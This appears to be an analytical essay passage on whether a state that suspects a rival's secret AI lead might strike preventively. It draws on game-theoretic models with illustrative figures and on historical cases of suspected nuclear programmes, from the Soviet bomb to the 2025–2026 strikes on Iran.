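Holmes adds that a state can reveal what a weapon does and still hide how it works. This is fairly straightforward with a missile but would be harder with a hacking tool, since a convincing demonstration on the rival's network would leave evidence for its engineers to study.

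An AI leader would have to decide separately for each kind of capability whether to reveal it. It could reveal a general lead in models without immediately losing it, because its rival would need months or years to catch up, although the news might prompt theft or sabotage. An individual software flaw is easy to fix once revealed, but if the leader's model found hundreds of them, the leader could use one to prove its ability and keep the rest secret. The rival might then disconnect its important systems altogether, which would also protect it from many of the remaining flaws.

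Green and Long would expect a state to keep secret any method of disarming its rival, because the leader would have only one such method and a warned rival could quickly send more submarines to sea, scatter its launchers and change its codes. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* notes that a capability which works only while secret can't serve as a threat, so its owner has to use it to benefit from it. The leader would then have to attack a nuclear power with a method nobody had tried in practice, which would be brute force rather than a fait accompli.

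The leader could instead reveal the method in a crisis and demand a concession. Long doubts that this achieves much unless the state can lock in what it gains. Otherwise the adversary backs down, repairs the weaknesses it has just learned about, and reopens the dispute two years later. A rival that yielded to an AI ultimatum would have reason to do the same. To make the concession permanent, the leader would have to demand something that kept the rival from recovering, such as control over its AI projects or its nuclear forces. A nuclear power would be most likely to risk war over a demand like that.

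Limited gains avoid most of these problems. Suppose the leader uses a hidden software flaw to blind a rival's coastal radar for one night, and lands troops on a disputed reef. The rival repairs the radar, so the leader can't use that flaw again, but the troops are still there and the rival must decide whether to go to war over a reef. If the plan fails, the leader loses some troops and some reputation, so it can act with much less than 99 per cent confidence. As in any land grab, it may still misjudge how much the rival cares about the territory.

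Between the United States and China, the most plausible AI fait accompli is a limited but lasting gain, which is also the more likely use of a hidden lead. Training a model in secret is feasible too, but it mainly gains the leader time and leaves the rival's forces intact. Disarming the rival would require AI research to speed up far beyond anything measured so far, or a cyberattack that prevented the rival from launching its nuclear forces for long enough to destroy them. Countries without nuclear weapons have less protection, because Fearon's argument does not cover them. Against such a country, a hidden lead could become decisive once the leader had built and deployed enough of what its models designed.

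## How does fear of a secret lead shorten the laggard's window?

A hidden AI lead may fall well short of letting the leader disarm a nuclear rival, but the laggard has to decide what to do before it knows how far the lead will go. Its window to act closes when the leader finishes building the capability. If the laggard can't see how close the leader is to finishing, it may have to act much sooner than it would against a project it could watch.

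### When the laggard can watch the project

Suppose the leader needs two years to build something the laggard considers intolerable, and the laggard can follow the work month by month. If a strike would work as well in the twenty-third month as in the first, the laggard has good reason to wait, because the project may hit technical trouble, the leader may change its mind, or the two governments may reach an agreement. The leader can also anticipate its rival's choice, and if it expects an attack shortly before completion, it has good reason not to start two years of work that it would never get to use.

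In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished windows of opportunity, in which a state's chance to attack successfully is fading, from windows of vulnerability, in which its defences are weakening. The laggard would face both, because it can sabotage the project now but may be unable to resist the result later. Van Evera also argued that states conceal their capabilities and plans when moving first brings an advantage. That concealment makes it harder for a rival to tell how much of its window is left.

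In Fearon's account of Germany before 1914, Russia was growing stronger whatever anyone did, and no German threat could have stopped it. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come instead from military investments. A government can decide not to make these investments, so a threat of preventive war can influence its decision. When the investments are perfectly transparent, this threat is enough to keep the peace. But if a state can hide them, it may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. Its adversary knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state has armed.

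### A hidden arms build-up

Debs and Monteiro call their two states the target, which chooses whether to arm, and the deterrer, which fears the result. In the AI case, the leader would be the target and the laggard the deterrer.

The game lasts two periods. At the start, the target decides whether to make a military investment. The deterrer detects an investment with a fixed probability and never gets a false alarm. It then either attacks or offers the target a share of whatever they are disputing, and the target accepts the offer or fights. The investment strengthens the target only in the second period, and an attack in the first period prevents this. David Lake, replying on the blog Duck of Minerva to their account of the Iraq War, called this delay the model's key innovation because it opens a window for preventive war.

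The figures below are invented, and the results come from putting them into Debs and Monteiro's formulas. The stake is worth 1 in each period. The target would spend 0.1 on arming and gain an extra 0.3 in the second period. A war would destroy 0.2. The deterrer would bear that whole loss if it attacked, because in peacetime it only has to offer the target what the target could get by fighting, and keeps the rest.

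If arming cost the target more than 0.3, it would not arm. If war would destroy more than 0.3, the deterrer would tolerate an armed target. Neither case leads to war, so the danger arises only when the shift in power is worth more than both the cost of arming and the damage from war, as it is here.

A deterrer that detected every investment would attack each time, because it loses 0.2 by attacking and 0.3 by letting the target arm. The target would lose the 0.1 it invested and gain nothing, so it does not arm. Imperfect detection can also work. If the deterrer attacks only when it detects an investment, the target gains 0.3 by escaping notice and nothing if caught. Investing 0.1 is then worthwhile only if the chance of escaping is above one in three, so a deterrer that detects at least two-thirds of investments can keep the peace.

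Below that level, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. If the deterrer trusted the target whenever it saw no sign of arming, the target would arm. If the target always armed, the deterrer would always attack, making arming pointless. But if the target never armed, the deterrer would go back to trusting it. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the target sometimes arms and the deterrer sometimes attacks without seeing any sign of arming. These probabilities can represent each side's uncertainty about what the other will do, since governments don't decide on war at random.

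| Chance of detecting an investment | Target arms | Deterrer attacks after seeing nothing | War | Share of wars against a target that was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 25% | 73% | 56% | 64% | 24% |
| 50% | 80% | 33% | 60% | 11% |
| 70% | Never | Never | Never | None |

A deterrer that has seen no evidence of arming is willing to attack once it thinks its target is at least two-thirds likely to be arming. That threshold is the 0.2 it would lose by fighting divided by the 0.3 it would save if the target were arming. An attack without evidence can therefore be rational, and it may hit a target that did nothing even though the deterrer has not misread anything.

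Better detection at first makes the target arm more often, because seeing nothing reassures the deterrer more, and the target can arm more often before the deterrer becomes suspicious enough to attack. Even so, Debs and Monteiro prove that wars, including mistaken ones, become less common in general as detection improves, and that the conditions for any war become harder to meet. With these figures, the chance of war declines slowly to about 57 per cent as detection approaches two-thirds and then drops to zero. Real governments would not behave so neatly, but the pattern suggests that a modest improvement in monitoring could achieve little or a great deal, depending on how good monitoring already is.

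The share of mistaken wars depends heavily on how much the target would gain by arming compared with what a war would destroy. If arming still gained the target 0.3 but a war destroyed only 0.03, the deterrer would be willing to attack if it saw a 10 per cent chance that the target was arming. With no detection, nine out of ten of its wars would then be against a target that was not arming. A laggard would be in a similar position if it believed that a finished AI capability would be decisive and that it could sabotage the project with little loss to itself.

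In a version of the game that continues indefinitely, Debs and Monteiro let a preventive war disarm the target only for a limited time. The deterrer then compares the damage an armed target would do in each period with the cost of the war, spread over all the periods in which the war keeps the target unarmed. For very patient states, a war that costs 0.2 and prevents the target from arming in the next three periods costs about 0.05 per period, because the cost is spread over those three periods and the period of the war itself. If the war had no effect beyond the period in which it was fought, it would cost the full 0.2 per period.

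The deterrer could also pay the target not to arm. But the payments make war more attractive, because war would disarm the target without them. Peace can therefore break down even between very patient states, although repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier.

### When no news becomes bad news

Debs and Monteiro's deterrer has to judge whether the target is arming, but governments often know that a programme exists and have to judge how far it has got. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this problem, with one state developing nuclear weapons and another imperfectly observing its progress. Without an agreement, the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. When the programme advances and when the observer finds out both depend on luck, so the same two governments could end up with a bomb that takes the observer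 by surprise, a tense crisis that passes, or a war.

The programme has two stages, and each attempt to complete a stage has a fixed chance of success. Occasionally the observer learns which stage the programme has reached. In the dangerous case, the observer would attack at once if it knew the programme was in the second stage, because the next success would produce a bomb. If it learns that the programme is still in the first stage, its worry drops to zero and then starts to build again.

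Between reports, the observer can judge the programme's progress only from the time that has passed, and Bas and Coe give a formula for this estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that each stage has a 10 per cent chance of success every month. One month after the last report, the observer should put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at 9 per cent. If there is still no news, the estimate rises to 33 per cent after five months and 50 per cent after ten. Bas and Coe prove that each further period of silence makes waiting less attractive to the observer. It may eventually attack without receiving any new report.

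The observer may then find that the programme was still in its first stage and that there might have been time to stop it in another way. This mistake differs from the one in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a mistaken attack hits a state that was not arming. In Bas and Coe's model, the state always pursues the weapon when there is no agreement, so a mistaken attack hits a programme that is less advanced than the observer feared.

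Continued silence doesn't always make an observer certain that a programme is close to a bomb. If the second stage were quicker than the first, with a 20 per cent chance of success every month, the observer's estimate of the probability that the programme had reached that stage would never rise above 44 per cent. A programme that had reached the second stage would probably have finished soon afterwards, so the absence of a bomb would suggest that it was stuck in the first. But this inference works only because Bas and Coe assume that everybody knows at once when the weapon is finished, as they would after a nuclear test. An AI model can be finished without any test that outsiders could see, so a laggard that had heard nothing for a year would have to consider that the project might already be complete.

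Bas and Coe also conclude that delaying a nuclear programme or monitoring it better may encourage proliferation. The formula helps explain the effect of delay. If sabotage cut the monthly chance of completing the first stage from 10 to 5 per cent, the observer's estimate after ten silent months would be 27 per cent instead of 50, and it would be more willing to let the programme continue. Better monitoring can have a similar effect, since an observer that expects a warning has less reason to attack early, and the programme may still finish before the warning arrives. Whether that is a bad result depends on how one weighs an additional nuclear power against a war that might have been unnecessary.

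In a later paper, Bas and Coe find that the two states can agree to end the programme only if they would otherwise end up in costly conflict. A deal is most likely either when the programme is rudimentary or when the observer believes it is close to success, and unlikely in between. A late deal has to be more generous to the state that gives up its programme, but it is also backed by a more severe threat, because the observer would punish cheating with immediate conflict and not just sanctions. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and keep working. The leader may therefore be most willing to bargain when waiting is most dangerous for the laggard.

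### What another month of waiting costs

The following example, with invented figures, shows how suspicion and timing combine. The laggard loses 100 if its rival completes the capability. It loses 30 if it strikes, whether or not there is anything to hit, and a strike works only before the project is complete. The laggard thinks the project is real with probability q. If it is real, there is a probability h that it will finish in any given month before the laggard can react, and the laggard would find out at the end of that month. Delaying the strike by a month gains the laggard 3.5 from another month of peace.

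If the laggard strikes now, it loses 30. If it plans to strike in a month instead, it will usually still lose 30, but with probability qh the project finishes first and the laggard loses 100. Waiting therefore adds 70qh to its average loss and saves 3.5, so waiting is better while 70qh is below 3.5, or qh is below 5 per cent.

If the laggard can watch the project, h is zero until the last month, so the laggard can wait almost to the end even if it is sure that the project is real. If the project is hidden, a monthly risk of one in twenty, as when q is 0.5 and h is 0.1, puts the laggard at the threshold for striking, and a slightly more worrying report would make it strike. Half of all strikes made on evidence like this would hit nothing, because half of the suspected projects would not exist.

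The threshold changes with the quality of the strike and with what the laggard can see.

| Situation | Extra loss if the project finishes first | Waiting pays while qh is below | A strike beats doing nothing only if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strike always works | 70 | 5% | 30% |
| The strike works half the time | 20 | 17.5% | 60% |
| The strike costs 10 and always works | 90 | 3.9% | 10% |
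| The strike always works, but completion stays hidden | 100 | 3.5% | 30% |

If the strike works only half the time, a laggard that strikes in time still expects to lose 80 when the project is real, 30 from the strike itself and an average of 50 from the chance that it fails. Waiting too long loses it only 20 more, so the threshold rises to 17.5 per cent. In the last row, the laggard doesn't learn that the project has finished, so it loses 30 on a useless strike as well as the 100, and each month of waiting adds more to its expected loss.

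The last column compares striking now with never striking. It assumes that a real project would eventually finish, and it leaves out the value of the peaceful months. With a q of 0.5, a strike that worked only half the time would not be worth making at all, while a cheap and reliable one could be worth making even if the project was probably imaginary. Making sabotage less effective or more costly would therefore protect the leader somewhat, even if the laggard remained just as suspicious.

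The laggard's estimates would also change over time. If the completion of a secret project would be visible, a month in which nothing emerged would lower q, the probability that such a project exists, from 50 to 47 per cent, and the laggard could wait a little longer. But h, the project's monthly chance of completion, could rise as the project aged. If h rose from 10 to 12 per cent, the monthly risk would rise from 5 to 5.7 per cent despite the quiet month. If completion would stay hidden, a quiet month would give the laggard no reassurance.

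### How well the assumptions fit AI

In all of these calculations, each country is a single decision-maker. That simplification is reasonable for a state nuclear programme but less so for American AI, where a company could pursue a project its government knew little about, and a foreign threat aimed at the government might never affect the company's decision. The laggard's officials may also disagree with each other. If the intelligence service put q at 0.7 and the economics ministry put it at 0.2, the result would depend on which of them the leadership believed. Such disagreements would often delay a strike, but they could also leave the decision to the most alarmed official.

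Debs and Monteiro's assumption that there are no false alarms is much harder to defend in AI. In their model, a deterrer that is good enough at detecting investments attacks only when it sees one, and it never sees one that isn't there, so the target can stay safe by not arming. An AI company invests whether or not anybody is pursuing a decisive advantage, so the laggard would see investment all the time. If ordinary commercial work could provoke an attack, restraint would protect the leader less, and the threat of attack would give it less reason to hold back.

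An AI project can also have a lower net cost than a weapons programme, because it can earn money along the way. In the example, the target paid 0.1 to arm, and the deterrer could keep the peace by detecting two-thirds of investments. If revenue reduced the net cost to 0.03, the deterrer would have to detect 90 per cent of investments, and if the net cost were zero, only perfect detection would be enough. But an attack would also destroy some of the project's commercial value, so the leader would have more to lose than a state whose secret weapons programme earned no money.

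In both models, the two sides know how much the new capability would shift the balance of power. In AI nobody knows, and the uncertainty makes an early strike harder to justify. Suppose the laggard in the monthly example thought there was a one in ten chance that it would lose 100 from the finished capability, and otherwise expected no loss. Its expected loss would be 10, so losing 30 to avoid it would make no sense even if the laggard were certain the project was real. With a q of 0.5, a strike would be better than doing nothing only if the laggard put the chance above 60 per cent. If its leaders share Fearon's doubts about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, those doubts are therefore also reasons to wait.

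*Peaceful Uncertainty* examines this assumption for shifts in power generally. In its model, states have to estimate future changes from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause war, but models in which states know what is coming predict too much war. It is unclear how far this would hold for AI, because past capabilities would be a poor guide to a sudden breakthrough, and a government that feared one might give more weight to the worst case than to the average.

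The timing depends most on the assumption that a strike would succeed. Bombing a data centre would not erase what the researchers know or any copies of the weights the leader kept elsewhere. In Debs and Monteiro's longer game, this would be a war that disarms the target only briefly, so the laggard would have to go to war again or accept that it had gained only a few months. Those months might still be worth having if the laggard had enough chips to catch up in that time.

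The laggard would also have to consider retaliation. Bas and Coe's observer already has nuclear weapons and is trying to stop a weaker state from getting them, whereas the AI laggard would be attacking a country that is ahead of it and may have nuclear weapons too. The cost of 30 would have to include any retaliation by the leader. If that cost were 60, waiting would be the better choice up to a monthly risk of 8.75 per cent, and the laggard would need to be more than 60 per cent sure that the project was real. If it were above 100, the laggard would do better to let the project finish, however strong its suspicion.

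## What did states do when they suspected a secret weapons programme?

Nuclear history offers the best evidence on whether suspicion leads to attack, because governments have had to judge their rivals' hidden programmes since the Second World War. In the first case, before anyone had a bomb, the United States began its own programme partly because it feared a German one. The Allies also attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water, which German scientists wanted for a reactor. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that a commando raid failed in 1942, bombing set production back by a few months in 1943, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water in 1944. When Germany collapsed, Allied investigators found that its scientists had never come close to a bomb.

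The Allies were already at war with Germany, so attacking one more factory needed little justification. In most later cases, the government that suspected a secret programme would have had to start the fighting.

| Case | What one side hid | When the rival learned | What the rival did | Was its belief right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1949 | How close its first bomb was | Days after the test | Debated preventive war, then rejected it | Right about the bomb, years out on the date |
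| Cuba, 1962 | Soviet nuclear missiles | Before all the sites were ready | Blockade, threat and concessions | Right about the missiles, unaware of many warheads |
| China, 1964 | Sites, design and timing | Several years before the test | Planned attacks and made none | Right about the bomb, wrong about its material |
| Iraq, 1981 | Perhaps the purpose of a declared reactor | No single moment | Israel bombed the reactor | Disputed |
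| Iraq, 1991 | A large enrichment programme | After the war | The US bombed known sites; inspectors found the rest | Far too low |
| Iraq, 2003 | No active weapons programme | Never, before the war | The US and its allies invaded | Wrong |
| Syria, 2007 | A reactor | Months before the raid | Israel bombed it | Very probably right |
| Iran, 2025 | Enrichment sites | 2002 and 2009 | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal, then bombing | Right about capability, disputed on intent |

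### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

American leaders knew that the Soviet Union was working on a bomb, and some senior officers argued for a preventive war while the United States still had a monopoly. American officials overestimated how long the monopoly would last. The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris days later. A CIA estimate dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

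The argument continued after the test because the Soviet Union could not yet deliver many bombs to American cities. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that the idea of a preventive war never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower recoiled from the expected deaths, saying there "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". A first strike became steadily less feasible as the Soviets built bombers and then long-range missiles. For several years, the United States knew about the weapon and could have attacked with a large advantage, but decided against it.

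China hid its programme more thoroughly. Its government announced none of its nuclear institutes and referred to plants by names such as Plant 404. Some sites were so far inland that American U-2 spy planes had difficulty reaching them. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs Washington's response from declassified documents. A US intelligence estimate confirmed the programme's existence in December 1960, and analysts presumed China would use plutonium, as other nuclear powers had for their first bombs.

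President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and suggested that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had already listed options ranging from a blockade to a tactical nuclear strike, while doubting that overt force was realistic. That September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether the planes carrying 300 to 500 men that far would be shot down.

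Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then did the analysis that nobody had done before Kennedy reached his view. In his first study, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike American territory. In his second, finished in April 1964 after Kennedy's death, he warned that the United States might not know all the targets for an attack. Destroying the known ones would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years, and China would then probably rebuild underground behind stronger air defences. Burr and Richelson think these studies may have helped discourage a strike, but President Lyndon Johnson also wanted to avoid a war with China and was facing an election.

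On 15 October 1964, a CIA assessment concluded that China could test a nuclear device at any time and probably would within six to eight months. China tested one the next day. The debris contained uranium-235, which astonished the analysts, who had suspected a plutonium reactor at Baotou. American planners had considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs there. The Baotou plant made a uranium compound used in enrichment, so a raid might have slowed the programme by accident. But it would have left the enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact.

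### Cuba

The United States discovered the Soviet fait accompli in Cuba before it was finished, but had not expected it. Kennedy publicly warned against placing nuclear missiles there in September 1962, when the shipments were already under way. On 19 September, American analysts judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would do so. A U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He spent most of a week weighing his options in secret before he announced a blockade. The crisis is one of two case studies in Altman's dissertation, which treats crises as contests in which one side looks for gaps in the other's red lines.

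Early discovery gave Kennedy alternatives to accepting the missiles or attacking them, but his information was still incomplete. His air commander warned that even a large strike would probably miss some missiles, and the medium-range ones were ready to fire by the end of the crisis. Nuclear warheads had also reached Cuba, including short-range ones that Soviet troops could have used against an invasion. American officials learned about the short-range warheads only decades later, so Kennedy would have ordered an early attack without knowing about that danger.

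### Israel's two raids

Fuhrmann describes two Israeli raids as surprise attacks. In one of them, in 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection body. Iraq hadn't hidden the building, so Israel acted on a judgement about its purpose. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said after the raid that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

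Historians still disagree about how useful the Osirak reactor would have been for making a bomb while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. After the raid, Iraq pursued uranium enrichment in secret. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, attacks of this kind can drive a programme underground and create a false sense of security abroad.

Israel learned that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush believed the air force could easily destroy it but that an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause severe "blowback". Israel bombed the reactor on its own in September 2007, before it began operating, and Syria bulldozed the remains. The IAEA later concluded that the building was very likely a reactor. American intelligence agencies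 were much less certain that Syria had a wider weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel.

Few leaders condemned the raid. Israel did not publicly admit it for more than ten years, which spared Syria from having to respond to an open humiliation.

### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed Iraq's known nuclear sites, including the Tuwaitha research centre. Many bombs missed, and some facilities survived because American planners didn't know they existed or where they were. After the war, inspectors uncovered a large programme that enriched uranium with electromagnets, an old method that outsiders had not expected Iraq to use. One of its plants, at Zaafaraniyah, was still largely intact when the US Navy hit it with cruise missiles in January 1993.

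In 2002 American intelligence made the opposite error, judging that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, although the State Department's own analysts disagreed. Inspectors returned that November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revival. The United States and its allies invaded the same month. Their search teams later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and held no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

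Iraq had helped create the suspicion. Saddam obstructed inspectors for years, and after his capture he told American interrogators that he had feared letting Iran see how weak Iraq was. The invasion resembles the mistaken wars in Debs and Monteiro's model, where a state attacks without having seen any sign of arming. In the model, though, the attacker has too little information, whereas in 2003 the American government had improving reports from inspectors and discounted them. Its analysts had missed a real programme in 1991, so they readily took a lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

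### Iran

An Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders exposed a second one, under a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, Western governments responded for years with sanctions, diplomacy and covert action. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, below the roughly 90 per cent a bomb usually requires.

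Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later that month. At the time, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Israel was therefore right that Iran could move quickly to a bomb, but this did not mean Iran had decided to do so. The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* notes that American intelligence had consistently assessed that Iran was not building one.

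*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) examines Iran's position between 2023 and 2025. In theory, the ability to build a bomb quickly might deter Iran's enemies, since an attack could prompt Iran to finish one. That ability could also provoke a preventive attack, as it did in June 2025.

The strikes left the attackers knowing less about the programme. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. It could no longer account for the 60 per cent enriched uranium either.

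Iran's refusal to let inspectors into its damaged sites does not prove that it is rebuilding them. The IAEA's director general told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair work there since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, Eisenstadt (2025) calls the attack a major gamble and says the extent of the damage is unclear. He thinks it could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb, but also those who prefer to keep the option open without building one.

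The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a much wider war. A draft agreement in June would have required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). But the war continued, and by early December the American naval blockade was still in place, Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed, and President Trump was saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran says it will not let inspectors back into the bombed sites until the war is over.

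### How often suspicion led to attack

These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, so they make attacks seem more common than they are. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons, and tested statistically what made such instances more likely.

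Fuhrmann's survey, which extends to a slightly later date, describes more than a dozen occasions on which states targeted nuclear facilities, only a handful of them outside wars already under way. The programmes targeted belonged to just four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. By the usual counts, roughly thirty states have at some time explored or sought nuclear weapons. Governments considered attacking six other programmes before those countries had established arsenals, but did not attack any of them.

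| Programme considered but not attacked | Who considered it |
|---|---|
| China | United States |
| Israel | Egypt |
| South Africa | Soviet Union |
| Pakistan | India |
| India | Pakistan |
| North Korea | United States and South Korea |

All six countries went on to build the bomb, and none of the four attacked has done so. The attacks do not explain the whole difference. Germany lost the war, and ending Iraq's programme after the raid on Osirak took a second war and years of inspections. Syria had only one reactor, and Iran could still build a bomb.

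Some of the six also kept their programmes hard to detect or prove throughout. South Africa built six bombs without ever openly testing one, and revealed them only in 1993, after dismantling them. Israel has never confirmed its arsenal. Pakistan kept its capability ambiguous until it tested in 1998. India had approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but called it off at the last minute.

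The true number of near-attacks is probably higher, since governments rarely publish plans they abandoned. Historians did not document the American discussion of striking China until 1988, a quarter of a century later. Counting only military strikes also leaves out cyberattacks, assassinations and sabotage, which a government that wants to avoid a war may be more likely to choose. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* uses a broader definition that includes them. Horschig, in *Turning a Blind Eye*, finds an overall increase in preventive attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2023, a period that ends before the bombing of Iran.

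### Who was attacked, and who was spared

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to strike, or seriously consider it, when they had a history of violent conflict with the target, the target's government was highly autocratic, or the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. A later team reran their data and code and reproduced the result for violent conflict, which confirms the calculation but not their choice of cases. Israel never struck Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria was hostile and perhaps interested in a bomb. Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the fact that the two had not fought a major war.

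More surprisingly, an earlier version of the study found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the documents, which show that Bush worried about blowback over Syria, Indian officials feared condemnation over Kahuta, and Robert Johnson listed Chinese retaliation among his objections. Possibly a sense of threat leads states to consider an attack, and the expected costs then matter most when the decision is close. That pattern would be hard to detect statistically because there are so few attacks.

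Nuclear weapons protected their owners much more reliably. American officers wanted to strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites during their border conflict in 1969, but neither country attacked. Libya could not find a partner for a raid on Israel's reactor at Dimona. Fuhrmann records one exception. In 1991 Iraq, which was already at war with a coalition led by a nuclear power, fired Scud missiles at Dimona and missed by a wide margin.

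Timing therefore mattered. Israel found the Syrian reactor, and the United States found the missiles in Cuba, early enough to stop them. But early warning did not always lead to an attack. The United States watched China's programme for nearly four years, long enough for someone to conclude that a strike would achieve little.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments ran these weapons programmes, but private companies run most of the leading AI projects. A government that wanted to give in to a foreign threat would therefore first have to decide whether it could lawfully order a company to stop.

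Civilian use also complicates the judgement. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor although it was under safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power plant while it was under construction, so civilian status did little to protect even nuclear facilities. But inspectors could measure how far uranium was from weapons grade, and AI has no accepted equivalent of the 3.67, 60 and 90 per cent enrichment levels.

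Nuclear programmes also tended to end in a test that outsiders could detect. American aircraft collected debris within days of the first Soviet and Chinese tests, confirming that those countries had the bomb. After a test, a would-be attacker also knew that it had missed its chance to stop the country from getting the bomb. An AI model needs no visible test, so South Africa's unannounced arsenal is a closer parallel to a secret AI lead than China's.

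Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each depended on one reactor that would take years to replace, whereas Fuhrmann counted six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. An AI company could keep copies of its model at several sites, so bombing those sites would probably be more like the Iranian case than the Syrian one.

The most important difference may be which side is stronger. In the Israeli raids, a state with nuclear weapons attacked a weaker one without them. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes, concludes that such conflict is more likely when the initial gap in power is large, and less likely as the rising state approaches parity. An AI laggard that attacked China or the United States would be attacking a nuclear-armed state, which states have almost always avoided doing. But the nuclear-armed rivals they left alone had bombs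 that could deter an attack, not disarm the other side, so the record contains no case in which a government believed that waiting would leave it unable to retaliate.

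## Would a lagging AI power act early?

Before the leader finished, a laggard that suspected a secret AI project could spy on it, speed up its own research, ask for a deal or for inspections, sabotage the project covertly, or attack it openly. The more severe the step, the more the laggard would have to know about the leader's progress, which the leader would be keeping secret.

### What the laggard could do

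Spying requires the least knowledge. The laggard only has to know which companies and agencies to watch, and if its spies are caught, the leader usually expels some people, prosecutes a few and improves its security. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six exercises that RAND, an American research institute, held on a similar problem. Participants had to advise the US president after intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They stressed the need to understand what developers in the United States and abroad were doing, because they had to judge technical claims that might be false.

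Spying can still alarm the leader, because an intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to corrupt them. A leader that finds an intruder in its network can't be sure whether the laggard wants to catch up or to commit sabotage.

The laggard can race harder as long as it believes faster progress is possible. A vague suspicion that the leader has a secret project is reason enough, because better AI is worth having even if the project doesn't exist. Participants in the RAND exercises often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and saw opportunities to give developers access to classified data. But racing harder could lead the laggard to test its systems less carefully, and the leader may notice and speed up too.

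A laggard that asks for a deal or for inspections has to know enough to recognise a bad offer. If it thinks the leader is two years from a breakthrough that is really six months away, it may accept a slow timetable, and the leader could finish while diplomats are still negotiating access for inspectors. By asking, the laggard also reveals that it is worried and perhaps unable to catch up.

Covert sabotage requires much better intelligence. The laggard must know which project matters, what it depends on, and whether the developer keeps copies elsewhere. Success would usually only delay the project. If the leader traced the damage to the laggard, it might retaliate. Even if it didn't retaliate, it would search its systems and might expel the laggard's spies along with the saboteurs, leaving the laggard with less information. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning, since a leader that blames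 a failed training run on an accident has no reason to change its plans.

An open attack on data centres or chip factories requires the most knowledge. The laggard has to be confident that the project is real and nearly finished, that an attack can destroy enough of it, and that the leader will keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might persuade itself that the war would stay limited. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and accept the risk of escalation rather than face an American superintelligence that would permanently undermine its security. They add that non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke full retaliation.

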